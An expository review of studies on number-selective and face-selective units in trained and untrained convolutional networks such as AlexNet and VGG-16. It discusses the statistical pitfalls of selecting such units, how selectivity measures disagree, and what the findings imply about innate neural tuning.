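Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to classify ImageNet photographs by their main object. They then removed its classification layers and tested the remaining layers on images of one dot or an even number of dots from 2 to 30.

Images with more dots usually have more total dot area, so the study used three sets of images. In the standard set, all dots had a radius of about 7 pixels. The first control set kept the total area at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between dots nearly constant. The second varied the shapes of the items but, for numbers above four, kept the same convex hull, which is the outline of a tight band around all of them. Each set had seven images per number, for a total of 336.

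A two-way analysis of variance then tested each unit in the last convolutional layer. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (*p* < 0.01) but not between the three sets, and the effect of number did not differ significantly between the sets. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria.

Each of these units responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it. The number with the strongest response was 1 for 1,110 units, 2 for 826 and 22 for only 19. The response curves fell more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones. On a logarithmic scale they were roughly symmetric and equally wide, like those of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small network to judge from the selective units' activations whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of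 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Number selectivity in untrained networks

Kim, Jang and colleagues looked for the same units in networks with random weights and found number-selective units with similar response curves. These units could be used to compare two numbers even when total area or dot size was misleading. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021) summarises their results.

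Untrained networks may have more number-selective units than trained ones. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the network of Nasr and colleagues random weights and found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found 7.7% in an untrained AlexNet and 5.7% in one trained on ImageNet. These results show that number selectivity can arise without exposure to natural images, though Nasr and colleagues had suggested it could be a by-product of that exposure.

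According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the selectivity comes from units in earlier layers whose activation only rises or only falls as the number of dots increases. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, describe a similar arrangement in older models of number perception. In a simplified version, a rising unit *R* gains 1 with each doubling beyond four dots, and a falling unit *F* loses 1 with each doubling up to four. A later unit can combine them as

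$$\max(0,\; 1 - 0.5R - 0.5F)$$

| Dots | Rising unit | Falling unit | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The later unit responds most to four dots, and its response curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. In a large random network, some units will have suitable weights by chance.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that rising and falling units are unnecessary. They found few of them (0.5% of the last layer), and removing them hardly changed the number-selective units. But they counted a unit as rising or falling only if it had already passed the test for number selectivity and its response closely followed a straight line. A unit that rises with number but also responds to dot size would have failed the test and stayed in the network, so their experiment does not rule out Kim and colleagues' explanation.

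### Selective units by chance

If researchers test thousands of units for face selectivity, some will pass by chance. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units whose activations are just noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher records each unit's response to 20 faces and 20 other images. The difference between a unit's two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/20) ≈ 0.32. If the researcher sets the cut-off so that 1% of noise units pass, about 100 units will pass, each with a difference above 0.74. Their average difference is 0.84, so a graph of their responses would appear to show a convincing preference for faces.

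Testing the units on held-out images, which were not used to choose them, reveals the error. On 40 new images, the average difference for these 100 units should be close to zero, and only about one should pass again. If all 100 instead had a true difference of 0.84, about 63 would pass again.

Zhang and Wu argue that the result of Nasr and colleagues is an error of this kind, because 336 images are too few for 37,632 units. But testing more units doesn't change the proportion expected to pass by chance. With a cut-off of 0.01, about 1% of units, or roughly 370, should pass by chance, and Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many. The true chance rate could be somewhat higher than 1%, because the test assumes normally distributed variation and ReLU outputs contain many zeros. Repeating the test with randomly shuffled number labels would measure that rate.

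### Number or another visual cue?

Zhang and Wu found stronger evidence by adding test images. When they increased the number of images per combination of number and set from seven to 20, the share of selective units in the trained network fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and with 80 images it fell to zero. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network.

The number-selective units probably do respond to number, but nearly all of them also respond slightly to the size, spacing or shape of the dots. To count as number-selective, a unit must show no significant difference between the three sets of dot images, and a larger sample makes small differences easier to detect. Units that respond to number can therefore fail the test in a larger sample, so their failure does not prove that they never existed.

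The controls do not rule out such cues. For example, the total length of the dots' edges rises with number in both the standard set and the first control set, from about 44 pixels for one dot to 1,319 for 30 dots in the standard set, and from about 123 to 673 in the control set. A unit that responds to edges would respond differently to different numbers in both sets, and with only seven images per combination, the test might miss the difference between the sets. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* by measuring how much cues such as area and density contribute to a network's number judgements.

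Units can pass the stricter test if a network is trained on number. When Zhang and Wu trained the same design to classify dot images by number, 68.4% of its units were selective, and about 60% remained selective with 100 images per combination. But the network didn't fully generalize. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when dot sizes varied 50% more than in training, although it stayed high for up to four dots.

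Despite the critique, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up by Nasr and Nieder, still describes number-tuned units as arising in both object-trained and untrained networks. Cho and colleagues, who share a co-author, Jaeson Jang, with the study by Kim and colleagues, also found the units in both kinds of network. But they argue that counting selective units does not capture what training adds.

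A trained AlexNet outperformed an untrained one on a harder task, in which the network's activations had to indicate which of two images had the larger proportion of white dots among black and white ones. In some pairs, that image had fewer white dots, such as three out of four against five out of ten. On these pairs, the untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained network scored 60.6%. On the ordinary task of choosing the image with more dots, they scored almost the same, 84.5% and 85.4%.

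Training on images also made the directions that represent number and proportion more distinct in all 12 models tested, including vision transformers. Self-supervised training and training on structured synthetic images had the same effect, so neither labels nor photographs are essential.

Other studies also found that training matters. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that groups of units represent number in photographs differently in trained and untrained AlexNets, and attributes the difference to experience with images. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* used a network with layers modelled on brain areas. In the layer modelled on the intraparietal sulcus, an area involved in number processing, sharp response curves like those of monkey neurons appeared only after training on number. Random weights may therefore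 be enough for a rough sensitivity to number in simple dot images, but not for every kind of number representation.

### Face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reported face-selective units in AlexNets with weights drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. An earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), had reported similar results after shuffling AlexNet's weights.

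The test images showed faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Baek and colleagues matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, and placed each object on a patterned background. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more strongly to 200 faces than to 200 images from each of the other classes (*P* < 0.001 in a rank-sum test, which compares the responses by rank).

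On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58%) passed, compared with only 0.008% in the first layer. Chance would produce at most about 22 such units in the last layer, and probably far fewer, because a unit had to pass the comparison with every other class. The selected units also responded more to faces in four new image sets, including computer-generated faces, so most of them can't be due to chance.

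Testing on held-out images can't rule out that a unit responds to a visual cue shared by the new and old faces. Faces have a typical layout of light and dark areas, with dark eyes above a lighter nose and cheeks, which a random unit could match by chance. Baek and colleagues found that scrambled faces, and altered faces that kept only the local texture, produced much weaker responses. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) also uses scrambled images to control for edges and textures. But scrambling also destroys the layout, so it can't distinguish a face detector from a unit that responds to a coarse arrangement of light and dark.

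The results for other objects suggest that the arrangement matters, and they show that faces are not a special case, at least in untrained networks. In the network that Baek and colleagues examined most closely, 465 units were selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. They found selective units for only 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the classes with the most units generally had simple shapes. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022) reports that untrained AlexNets had an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors.

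The units do tolerate some changes to the image. Baek and colleagues found that the units still responded more to faces over a fairly wide range of sizes, positions and rotations. The toilet-selective units that Cheon and colleagues studied kept their preference over a wider range of viewing angles than pixel similarity between the images could explain.

A face-selective unit here is a single position in a channel, and Baek and colleagues found that other positions in the same channel could have different preferences. The 250 selective positions average about one for each of the 256 channels. In network dissection, a channel is an object detector only if it marks the object wherever it appears, so few of these channels are likely to be face detectors in that sense.

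### The detection task

Baek and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to distinguish faces from other objects, using only the untrained network's activations. With the 465 face-selective units, it did almost as well as with all 43,264 units, and much better than with 465 units that weren't selective for any class.

But the classifier did about equally well with units selective for the other objects. Face-selective units therefore carry enough information for this task, but they aren't necessary for it. The classifier also learned from labelled faces, so part of the system was trained, even though the network's weights were random.

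Random weights are of limited use for harder face tasks. *Challenging the Classical View* trained classifiers on an untrained network's activations for two views of each face and tested them on a third. The classifiers identified the person in only 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the layer, and recognised facial expressions with close to chance accuracy.

### Face units after training

To see how training changes face selectivity, Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of images. The first contained 500 ImageNet classes with no recognisable faces, the second was the full ImageNet, and the third added a class of faces.

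| Training images | Strength of face selectivity, compared with untrained | Face detection, compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Without recognisable faces | Lower | Lower |
| Full ImageNet | Lower | Not stated |
| ImageNet plus a face class | Higher | Higher |

Even with the added face class, the trained network had fewer face-selective units than the untrained one. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the strongly selective units and removes the weakly selective ones. Two other differences between the sets complicate the comparison. The set without faces had half as many classes, and the third set added a face label as well as face images, so the increase in selectivity could come from learning to label faces and not just from exposure to them.

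Networks trained only on objects can have features useful for recognising faces. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five networks trained on ImageNet, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer to distinguish faces from objects. All five were over 97% accurate on new images. They were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on upside-down faces than on upright ones, and four of the five showed no such loss for objects. They also classified 13% to 20% of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects.

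Between 10% and 20% of the units feeding into the last layer responded preferentially to faces. The cut-off was *p* < 0.05, so up to 5% of the units tested could have passed by chance.

Several of these networks may have been trained on photographs with visible human faces. Zhao and colleagues describe the networks as having no experience of human faces because ImageNet's publishers have blurred the faces in its photographs, but the blurring dates from 2021 and the standard weights for several of the networks are older. A second experiment used networks trained on another collection, Caltech-256, with and without its animal pictures. The face effects persisted without the animal pictures, so they do not depend on animal faces.

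### Disagreement between selectivity measures

The number of face-selective units also depends on the definition. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures on a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. One measure requires a unit's response to faces to be at least twice its response to other images. Another, *d*′, divides the difference between the two averages by their typical spread:

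$$d' = \frac{\bar R_{\text{face}}-\bar R_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{face}}^2+\sigma_{\text{other}}^2)/2}}$$

Here *R̄* is a unit's average response to a class and σ is its standard deviation. Lado and Dobs required *d*′ to be above 0.65. The other two measures were significance tests, including the rank-sum test that Baek and colleagues used. Two invented units show how the first two measures can disagree:

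| | Average for faces | Average for other images | Standard deviation of both | Ratio | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 (passes) | 0.25 (fails) |
| Second unit | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 (fails) | 1.00 (passes) |

In the real network, the ratio measure classified up to 20% of single positions as face-selective, while the other three classified at most 3%. For whole channels, *d*′ classified the most as face-selective, up to 35%. The measures' names are also confusing, because Lado and Dobs call the ratio measure the face selectivity index, while Baek and colleagues use that name for the formula for *d*′.

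From the middle layers on, the measures agreed more closely in a trained network than in an untrained one, so claims about untrained networks depend more on the choice of measure. Gale and colleagues found that measures of object selectivity in AlexNet disagreed in a similar way.

### Function and innateness

A unit can be selective without affecting what the network does. Lado and Dobs tested this by removing channels and measuring the damage to face recognition. The ratio measure best matched the ranking of channels by damage, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29. The four measures ranked the channels differently, but choosing channels by any of them gave about the same accuracy in identifying people.

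Removing units can also show that they matter. Earlier work on the VGG-16 that Lado and Dobs used had found channels whose removal mainly harmed face recognition, but that network was trained on faces. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that, in a network not trained on numbers, removing units tuned to zero impaired judgements of zero. An untrained network has no task of its own, so removing its units can only show which units a classifier trained on its activations relied on.

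Selectivity in random networks shows that experience isn't logically necessary for a unit to respond more to faces or to a particular number. This doesn't prove that animals are born with such cells for the same reason. People designed the structure of even an untrained AlexNet, including its layers, ReLU and filters that repeat across the image. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition is not biologically plausible and that the brain's initial wiring may depend on genes. They don't claim that the selectivity of a random network matches that of adult animals.

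Their model could help reconcile two findings about monkeys. Researchers have found neurons broadly tuned to faces in month-old monkeys, but monkeys raised without seeing faces don't develop normal face-selective areas. In the model, random wiring provides weak face selectivity at the start, and training without faces reduces it. Month-old monkeys have already seen faces, though, so these findings don't show whether the selectivity was present at birth.
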